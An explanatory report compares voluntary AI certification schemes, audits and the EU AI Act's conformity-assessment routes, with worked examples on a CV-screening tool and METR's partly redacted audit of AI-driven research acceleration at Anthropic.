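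New lead assessors pay $999 a year for the licence, and companies pay $499 a year for each registry listing. Upgrading an assessed product to full certification costs a one-time fee of $2,999. IEEE deducts the listing fee from this, so a company that has just paid $499 would owe another $2,500. On its European site, IEEE gives no set price for full certification and says only that the cost depends on size and scope.

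The cheaper option may help a small firm find its product's weaknesses. But the logo carries the same brand name as the certification mark, and few shoppers will know that "assessed with" means less than "certified". IEEE SA advertises that the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI", though at most it shows that the company had a trained assessor look at its product.

### Testing companies with their own schemes

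Testing companies already inspect lifts, cars and medical devices, and many of them now want to do the same for AI. Often the same company writes the scheme, examines the product and issues the certificate, while the applicant pays.

TRUSTIFAI, an Austrian joint venture of the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz, developed a certification scheme called Trusted AI. TRUSTIFAI's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) ("Trustworthy AI") describes the company's services as an initial review, an analysis of what an applicant still lacks, and technical inspections, followed by certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. The certifier is therefore a part-owner of the company that prepares applicants for certification, as is the university, which brings research expertise to the scheme.

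According to TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), the three parts of the scheme's audit catalogue are secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. Functional trustworthiness means that the system works well enough for a defined use. TÜV AUSTRIA deliberately began with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Such models are easier to assess because the assessor can compare their answers with the correct ones.

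Suppose a factory uses a camera system to find cracked bottles and wants it to miss fewer than 1% of them. An assessor takes a random sample of 299 cracked bottles from the production line, and the system detects all of them. A system that missed 1% of cracked bottles would pass this test with probability 0.99^299, or about 5%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the system meets the target on that line. If the factory changes the lighting or starts using green glass, the sample no longer represents the work the system does. No equally simple calculation shows whether a chatbot respects a person's dignity.

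Michael Weberberger, TRUSTIFAI's managing director, says that companies can have their systems certified today without waiting for future programmes. TRUSTIFAI reports using its methods in "numerous" projects but does not say how many certificates it has issued.

Ten days before Weberberger's statement, the German TÜV organisations had announced such a programme. They are separate companies that share a name, and several compete with one another. On 7 September 2026, their association, TÜV-Verband, said in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* ("TÜV organisations develop certification for trustworthy AI") that the joint certificate should be available from the end of the year. By 26 November, the start had moved to 2027, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* ("TÜV organisations bring AI certification into regular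 operation"). The trial partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege. The programme has not started regular operation, so there is no record of ordinary applicants passing or failing.

TÜV AI.Lab, which the TÜV organisations set up in 2023, developed the criteria. As Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* ("TÜV starts joint AI certification programme in 2027"), reports, companies will be able to choose among three certificates:

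- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- **AI Risk Coverage** looks at the risks of a particular use. Assessors study documents and visit the site to check how the provider limits those risks.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

This design is sensible because a text-summarising tool and a police system need different examinations. It also means "TÜV-certified AI" will be a poor description of a product. A buyer who cares about reliability will want to know whether the product has the AI Assurance certificate and which properties the assessors tested.

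The TÜV association supports its case with a survey of 1,009 people in Germany. Hesse reports that 73% considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trusted most to test AI for safety, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers. The association represents companies that sell such tests, so it has an interest in these results. The survey shows that people like the idea of outside checks, but it does not show whether they would understand the three certificates or pay more for a certified product.

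The joint programme will also have to compete with the TÜV companies' own marks. TÜV SÜD has one for low-risk AI, and Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists the mark's first uses as energy-saving automatic sliding doors and driverless vehicles that move goods around a site. A customer could therefore encounter three marks from TÜV SÜD: its own, the joint TÜV certificate and IEEE's.

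The British Standards Institution (BSI), which both publishes standards and sells certification, launched AI assurance schemes in October 2026. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) lists high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. A good result for a language model's performance wouldn't show that its developer manages risks well, or vice versa. "Assurance" is broader than "certification", so a buyer would need to ask whether a particular BSI assessment ended in a certificate.

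Newer firms are also entering the market. AIQA Global, a Chicago company that rates how organisations govern AI, launched a "Certified Product Seal" in November 2026. The headline of its press release, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), makes the same argument about hidden quality that economists make for certificates. But a seal on a product can make a governance rating look like a product test, so buyers should find out whether anyone tested the product itself before relying on the seal.

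### Governments: some certify, others supply tests

Malta was an early case of a state certifying AI directly. In 2019 it introduced a voluntary national programme under a public regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The authority sets the requirements, approved systems auditors examine the technology, and the authority decides whether to certify it. The applicant pays for the audit. This arrangement is close to the textbook division between assessor and certifier. The public may give more weight to a public body's decision than to a private company's, though the authority's staff still depend on the auditor's report.

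South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body that works closely with the government, introduced its Certification of AI Trustworthiness in 2023. The association both examines the systems and issues the certificates. South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, allows the government to support such voluntary certification. The law also calls on companies to try to obtain certification for "high-impact" AI, roughly the counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, before offering it. This gives companies more reason to apply, but they can still sell a system without a certificate.

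Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a set of software tests for AI systems, in 2022 and released it as open source the following year. A company can run the tests on its own system and answer questions about its procedures, and the software then produces a report. If the company does this itself, the result is a first-party assessment, though the tests can still be good. The company can also give the report to customers or hire an outside tester. But AI Verify sets no pass mark for ethics, and nobody at the authority decides whether the system deserves a certificate, so a company would be wrong to call its product "certified by AI Verify."

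Germany has a comparable tool for AI below the high-risk threshold. In November 2025 the partners in MISSION KI, a national initiative on AI and the data economy, presented a quality standard and an online testing portal. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a statement from VDE, the electrical engineers' association that took part, describes the portal as a structured way to evaluate a system's quality. Using the portal does not certify a system, though a certifier could use such a standard later.

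Supplying tests is cheaper for governments than certifying, and a government that only supplies tests does not have to defend a certificate after something goes wrong. It also leaves open who checks the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI systems. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. The review does not measure product certification directly, but a country weak in technical evaluation would probably find it harder to run its own certification scheme.

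### Non-profit labels

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, launched the Digital Trust Label in 2022 for ordinary users of apps and websites. Outside auditors check a particular digital service against criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users, which includes telling them when an automated system makes decisions about them. The label is not mainly an AI certificate, and a service could earn it without using AI. It may be more useful to a bank customer than a certificate for one model, because the customer deals with the whole service, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a credit-scoring model treats women fairly.

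ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded in the United States in 2016, is a scheme owner that also certifies individuals. Its volunteers write detailed audit criteria for AI systems, and it trains people to use them. Outside auditors can then apply the criteria to a company's system, but ForHumanity does not assess companies' systems itself. "ForHumanity certified" on an auditor's profile means that the person met its requirements, not that any system the auditor has worked on did.

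A non-profit that owns certification criteria has less reason than a testing company to set easy criteria so it can sell more certificates. But it still needs money, and the auditors who use its criteria usually get their fees from the companies they examine.

### Insurance and AI agents

A different kind of certifier has emerged for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote a standard for agents called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside auditors check a company's safeguards, and the scheme also requires technical tests of the agent. AIUC intends insurers to use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

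In theory, insurers have a financial reason to want accurate certification. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 million if an AI agent causes a serious loss, and auditors estimate one such loss every hundred years. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. If the real rate is one loss every twenty years, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, and a $10,000 premium leaves the insurer $40,000 short each year on average. The insurer would soon want stricter audits.

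This works best when whoever sets the standard also bears some of the losses. If a different company carries the risk, a bad certificate hurts the standard-setter only through its reputation and future business. The incentive also applies only to harms that lead to claims. A customer-service agent that gives worse help to people with poor English might never cost the insurer anything. So an insured agent may be safer for the company that uses it without being fairer to the people who deal with it. New agents also have little loss history, so the premium is partly a guess.

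### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation behind the product

Anthropic and Salesforce have announced management-system certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. International committees write the standard, and each applicant pays its own certifier. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It assigns responsibility for AI, sets objectives, assesses risks and considers how its systems might affect individuals and society. It then chooses controls, such as documenting data sources or recording how a system behaves in use, and explains any it leaves out. After that, it must monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

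A certifier's auditors normally begin by reviewing the organisation's documents and checking whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see how the organisation works in practice. If a required risk assessment is missing, the organisation has to correct this. The certifier then reviews the findings and decides whether to issue the certificate.

None of this sets a minimum accuracy for a medical chatbot or a maximum gap between men and women in a hiring tool. The organisation sets many of its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. For example, a recruitment company might require a director's approval for any tool whose error rates differ by more than ten percentage points between groups. If one of its tools has a gap of nine points, the company can record the gap and sell the tool without the director's approval. An auditor might question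 the policy, but the company could have a working management system and still sell a tool that many people would call unfair.

The certificate is still useful because a company that records problems and assigns someone to fix them is more likely to notice the nine-point gap than one that does neither. A buyer who will depend on a supplier for years has good reason to care about this. But the buyer should check whether the certificate's scope includes the team that makes the product, and then ask for separate evidence about the product.

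Some certifiers try to connect ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) ("Tested AI application") draws on both to set requirements for a seal on a single application. The assessor first confirms that the product is an AI system and does not involve a prohibited practice. Other requirements cover transparency, including information about third-party involvement. Because the seal applies to an application, it is not an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

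### The main types compared

The applicant normally pays for the assessment in all of these schemes. AI Verify and the MISSION KI portal are not in the table because they supply tests but do not issue certificates.

| Type of certifier | Example | Who writes the criteria | Who examines and decides | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional association | IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE SA | An assessor examines; an authorised certifier decides | One product, service or system, against the criteria sets chosen for it |
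| Testing company with research partners | Trusted AI, Austria | TRUSTIFAI and its owners | TÜV AUSTRIA certifies after technical inspections | An AI system for a defined use |
| Group of testing companies | Joint TÜV programme, from 2027 | TÜV AI.Lab | The TÜV organisations | An AI system, at one of three depths of examination |
| Public authority | Malta's national programme | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Approved auditors examine; the authority decides | A particular technology |
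| State-backed standards body | South Korea's Certification of AI Trustworthiness | Telecommunications Technology Association | The same association | An AI product or service |
| Non-profit label | Digital Trust Label | Swiss Digital Initiative | Outside auditors examine; the initiative awards the label | A digital service, with or without AI |
| Insurance-linked scheme | AIUC-1 | AIUC | Outside auditors examine, with technical tests | An AI agent and the safeguards around it |
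| Management-system certifier | Schellman, for ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC committees | The certifier's auditors examine; the certifier decides | How an organisation governs its AI work |

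## How does the EU's conformity assessment differ from voluntary certification?

Once the relevant rules apply, a provider must complete a legal conformity assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark before it can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. None of these voluntary certificates gives it the right to sell. But for seven of the eight areas on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider normally assesses its own system without an outside body.

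### Which systems need an outside assessor

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses under eight points: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. Article 43 sets the conformity assessment route for each group. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows what changed in 2026.

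The provider must use internal control for points 2 to 8, which cover everything on the list except biometrics, and cannot apply to a notified body for a certificate instead. A company that wants an outside assessment of its exam-marking software therefore has to find a voluntary scheme.

Point 1 covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data or read their emotions. Their providers may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard, and systems that meet it are presumed to conform once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt if the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard. A provider that has applied neither, or only part of a standard,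 must use a notified body. If the EU has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

Austrian researchers assessed emotion-recognition software using a Fraunhofer catalogue, which is not a harmonised standard. A company that sold the software under the EU's new rules based on the same self-assessment would be breaking the law.

The provider of a biometric system can normally choose any notified body. But when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Market surveillance authorities are the public authorities that check products already on the market.

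For AI in products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. For example, if medical-device law requires a notified body to assess software that looks for fractures on X-rays, the same body also checks the software against the AI Act's requirements.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), confirms that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. It also removes machinery from this group of product laws. The Commission will instead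 add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for any required third-party assessment of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI in the largest online platforms. Exceptions include AI in products. The Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

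### What the provider or notified body does

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it verifies that the design and development process and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

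Internal control under Annex VI is mostly the provider's review of its own documentation. The provider should have tested the system during development and recorded the results, and the annex has no separate step for running it again.

Under the notified-body route in Annex VII, the provider applies with documents on its quality management system and the AI system, and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to apply to several bodies and choose the most lenient.

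The notified body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Annex VII protects trade secrets better than Quiniou's demand for source code from the start, but assessors and providers may argue about when "all other reasonable means" have been exhausted.

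If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for a limited period. If it fails, the notified body refuses and gives detailed reasons. A provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before reapplying. After certification, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically, can enter the premises where the provider develops its systems, and may run further tests. As written, the rules require a much more thorough examination than a review of a Case for Ethics.

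Market surveillance authorities can allow a system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authorisation is temporary, and the authority can grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Section 2 requirements.

### What the buyer and the public can see

Both routes end with an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, lists any harmonised standards the provider used and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. It must include the signatory's name, function and signature. The provider keeps it available to the authorities for ten years.

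The provider then adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The number must also appear in any advertising that mentions the system's CE marking. If a hiring tool's CE mark has no number, buyers can tell that the provider assessed the tool itself.

Before selling most Annex III systems, the provider must also register them in an EU database. The entry includes the system's purpose, a basic description of its data and operating logic, the declaration, the instructions for use and details of any notified body's certificate. It doesn't include the technical documentation or test results. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section. Providers register critical-infrastructure systems nationally instead.

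A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III, for instance because the system poses no significant risk to anyone's rights. The provider then skips legal conformity assessment. It still has to register the system and say which exemption it relies on, but since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to submit a short summary of its grounds. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but outsiders now have less information to check whether an exemption is justified.

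### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

Providers do not yet have to follow any of these procedures. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in Annex I products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lawmakers attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. They thought keeping the original date would raise costs more than was justified.

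Providers of systems already on the market have longer to comply. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that tool without legal conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. For several years, two similar tools may be on sale when only one has been assessed. The exemption also gives providers a reason to release a product just before the deadline and then avoid improving it much.

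The standards are behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Commission lists ten subjects for the requested standards, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

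So far the EU has cited a standard, EN 18286, on one of the ten. It sets out how AI providers should build and maintain a quality management system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Standards on the other nine were still in development that month.

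EN 18286 helps a provider with the first step of internal control, but it concerns the company's organisation and does not set an accuracy level for any product. Its legal effect is also slightly awkward, because Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently expect the standard to confer one. A biometric provider still has no cited standards for the Section 2 requirements. If the rules applied today, that provider would have to use a notified body, unless common specifications covered those requirements.

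In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman asks for more openness about how these standards are drafted. In a case on AI standards, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to cite it in the Official Journal. Openness about the drafting matters because the Act's requirements are general, so the standards will do much to determine what counts as good enough data or adequate human oversight. Quiniou's worry about industry-dominated committees also applies here.

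Notified bodies are behind schedule too. The legal framework for designating them has applied since August 2025, but lawmakers cited delays in setting up national assessment systems when they postponed the rules in July 2026. It is unclear how many notified bodies will be ready in time.

The amendments try to speed up designation. A body applying to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can make a single application where medical-device law provides for one. Notified bodies already designated under the product laws may also temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for products apply. Any authority that takes longer than six months to process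 an application could leave manufacturers waiting.

Designation covers only the types of system that a body is competent to assess. A new annex gives each type a code, including emotion recognition and expert systems based on written rules. This is sensible, since someone who can read a decision tree may be a poor judge of a neural network. It also means that a country could have several notified bodies but none designated to assess a particular product.

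### A CV-screening tool under both systems

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the top twenty. Employment is point 4 of Annex III, so the company has to use internal control. (The company and its figures are invented.)

The company starts by setting up a quality management system that follows EN 18286. It names a person responsible for compliance and writes procedures for testing, handling complaints and approving new versions.

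Next, the company turns to the technical documentation. The developers tested the tool on applications from equally qualified men and women, and it shortlisted 30% of the men and 25% of the women. The Act requires providers to look for such biases and take measures against them, but it does not set a maximum gap, so the company has to decide whether five percentage points is acceptable. One company might discover that the tool marks people down for career breaks, fix this and test again. Another might leave the gap alone and write that recruiters make the final decision anyway. A market surveillance authority might later reject that explanation, but nobody outside the company has to see it before the tool goes on sale.

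The company might also want to test for ethnic bias, which is difficult because most CVs do not state ethnicity. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This could give better evidence than guessing people's backgrounds from their names, but a provider that does not want to know whether its system is biased is unlikely to test it thoroughly.

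In the last step, the company checks that its practice matches the documents. For example, if the documentation says that recruiters can see rejected applicants and overrule the score, someone should confirm that the released version allows both. A director then signs the declaration, and the company adds the CE mark, registers the tool and starts selling it. If the tool meets the requirements, this is all lawful even though no outside examiner has been involved.

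If a large customer also asks for an ethics certificate, the company can apply to a scheme such as IEEE CertifAIEd and reuse most of its file. Unlike the compulsory conformity assessment, this optional procedure involves an outside certifier. If the bias criteria apply, the certifier may ask why a five-point gap is acceptable and refuse the certificate if the answer is poor.

The ethics certificate adds a check by someone outside the company, who can refuse to certify the system before the customer signs a contract. But it isn't better evidence on every point, because the legal requirements include accuracy and cybersecurity, which an ethics scheme may barely cover.

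The two results are also independent. The company can go on selling the tool if the certifier refuses, as long as the tool meets the law. Even with a certificate, the company still has to complete every step of internal control, or the tool would be illegal to sell once the rules apply.

| | Internal control | Assessment by a notified body | Voluntary certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for Annex III points 2 to 8; an option for biometrics if the provider has applied standards or common specifications | Compulsory for other biometric systems and for many products | None in itself, though a contract can require it |
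| Who decides | The provider | The notified body, or a public authority for some biometric systems | The certifier |
| Criteria | Section 2 of the Act, plus Article 17 on quality management | The same, plus the product's own law where there is one | Whatever the scheme owner has written |
| Object | One high-risk system and the provider's quality management system | The same | A system, an organisation or a person, depending on the scheme |
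| Publicity | CE mark; for most Annex III systems, an entry in a public database | CE mark with the notified body's number; certificate details in the database for most biometric systems | A mark, and sometimes a registry entry |
| Effect of failure | The provider may not sell the system; if it does so anyway, authorities can impose fines or have the system withdrawn | No certificate, so no lawful sale until the provider fixes the problem and reapplies | No certificate, but the provider can still sell the system if it meets the law |

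### What a voluntary certificate is worth in law

Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor an ethics mark gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Article 40 reserves the presumption for harmonised standards that the EU has cited in the Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a company that follows EN 18286 can rely on that standard without paying for certification. A certificate would help to prove that the company follows it, though a market surveillance authority could still check this itself.

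A voluntary certificate can be useful in other ways. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system already keeps risk assessments and records that it can adapt for the documentation the Act requires. Assessment for a seal such as TÜV Saarland's, which draws on the Act's requirements, may reveal gaps before an authority finds them. A customer can also make a certificate a condition of the contract, so that a supplier that loses it breaches the contract.

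Cybersecurity is the main exception. Under Article 42, a high-risk system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them and only if the EU has cited the scheme in the Official Journal. The CV tool's maker could use such a certificate to show that outsiders cannot easily tamper with the scores, but would still have to show separately how the tool treats women.

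This presumption requires a scheme that the EU has recognised, but not an independent examination. Article 42 also accepts a "statement of conformity" issued under a recognised scheme, which in EU cybersecurity law is a manufacturer's statement about its own product. An independent examination under a private scheme may be thorough and still have no special status in law.

The 2026 amendments added a similar rule for systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If a system meets the conditions in that law, authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

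One other presumption requires no certificate. If a provider trains and tests a system on data that reflects the place and setting of its intended use, the law presumes that the system meets the Act's requirement for data suited to that setting. A CV tool trained on German applications might benefit if it is sold to German employers, but probably not if it is sold in Spain.

### Is the provider's own assessment enough?

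Cost is the most obvious argument for internal control. An outside assessment takes time and money, and this burdens small companies most. Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden by giving them a simplified documentation form that notified bodies must accept.

Assessors are also scarce. To use invented numbers, if 3,000 hiring, education and credit tools each needed 40 days of an assessor's time, the work would take 120,000 days, or a year for 600 people working 200 days each. With only 100 qualified assessors, the last provider would wait six years. Rushed assessments by poorly trained staff might be worse than none, because buyers would trust the results.

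Defenders of internal control can also point to liability. The provider knows its system best and signs the declaration under its sole responsibility, so it can't blame an assessor for missing something. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the documentation, inspect the provider, and order it to fix the system or take it off the market. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises and can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to hand over information.

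But these powers deter a provider only if it expects to be caught. Suppose removing a bias from a hiring tool would cost €300,000, and the company would lose €2 million if an authority discovered the bias. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is €100,000, so a company that cared only about money would leave the tool as it is. Fixing it would pay only if the chance of discovery were above 15%. Many companies care about more than money, but the law is most needed to deter those that don't.

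Later enforcement is especially difficult in hiring. Rejected applicants cannot detect bias from a single decision, so few will have grounds to complain. Even when an authority finds a problem, the people the tool rejected have already lost the jobs.

The lack of standards further weakens self-assessment. A biometric provider may assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications, but Article 43 sets no such condition for a hiring tool. Its maker can interpret the general requirements and then judge whether it has met its own interpretation. The Austrian researchers did this in good faith when they excused their own software's weakness with older faces.

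Nobody can yet measure how well internal control works under the AI Act, since the rules have not applied to anyone. Internal control seems defensible where the standards are precise and the authorities regularly test products themselves. For hiring tools, the standards do not exist yet and the authorities' capacity is uncertain, so the case against relying on the provider alone looks stronger at present. An outside assessor would not solve everything, because the provider pays for that assessment too.

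Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas in Annex III. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could, for example, have notified bodies examine the bias tests of hiring tools and leave the rest of the assessment to the provider. That would require far fewer assessors than a full examination of every system.

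## How do voluntary audits differ from certification?

An audit produces a report of findings, while certification produces a decision to grant or refuse a certificate, though both can rest on the same examination. Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, but that it has scored too few applicants over 60 to judge how it treats them, and that the developer refused to share some of the training data. A certifier with the same evidence would have to decide whether it is good enough to certify the tool. If the tool is certified, buyers see a certification mark but don't learn that its treatment of applicants over 60 is unknown.

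The detail in the report helps a buyer who can interpret it. A firm that hires mostly older drivers would treat the missing evidence as a reason to choose another tool, while a firm with different applicants might care more about the training data. But an employer choosing among twelve tools could have to read 480 pages of reports from auditors who asked different questions and measured bias differently. Twelve certificates from one scheme are much easier to compare, and the employer doesn't need to understand statistics to use them.

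Auditors also have more freedom than certifiers. They can investigate unexpected findings, describe a conclusion as probable, or record disagreements within the team. A certifier has to hold every applicant to the same published requirements, which is fairer to applicants but leaves less room to address problems the scheme owner didn't anticipate.

A company can also shape a voluntary audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company could, for example, commission three audits and publish only the most favorable one.

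### METR's audit of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an audit can report and omit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors may move faster than outsiders can check.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for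 unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The team therefore examined records and questioned people, much as an auditor of a management system does, although the records included test results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for opening its records. The company can't publish all of its safety-relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the unpublished information and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In principle, this gives the public some of the benefit of disclosure without all of its drawbacks.

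Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

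Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It was much more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

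The team also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa explains that this differs so much from the main estimate because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait for the training run, or run ten quick experiments and learn nothing useful. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An auditor can include a weak figure like this and explain its weakness, whereas a certifier would have to decide whether to count it.

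### A figure just under the line

A pass mark can hide how close a result is to the threshold. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

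If a certifier had required a figure below two, 1.97 would have passed, and the company would have received the same certificate as one at 1.1. METR was free to report two findings that a single pass or fail could not express together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

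Auditors can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. This criticism left open whether the risk was high. A certifier would have refused the certificate, and the reason would probably not have appeared in a public register.

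### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny.

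Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every other laboratory would be interested in how one laboratory doubled its pace. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise, and suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full version. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

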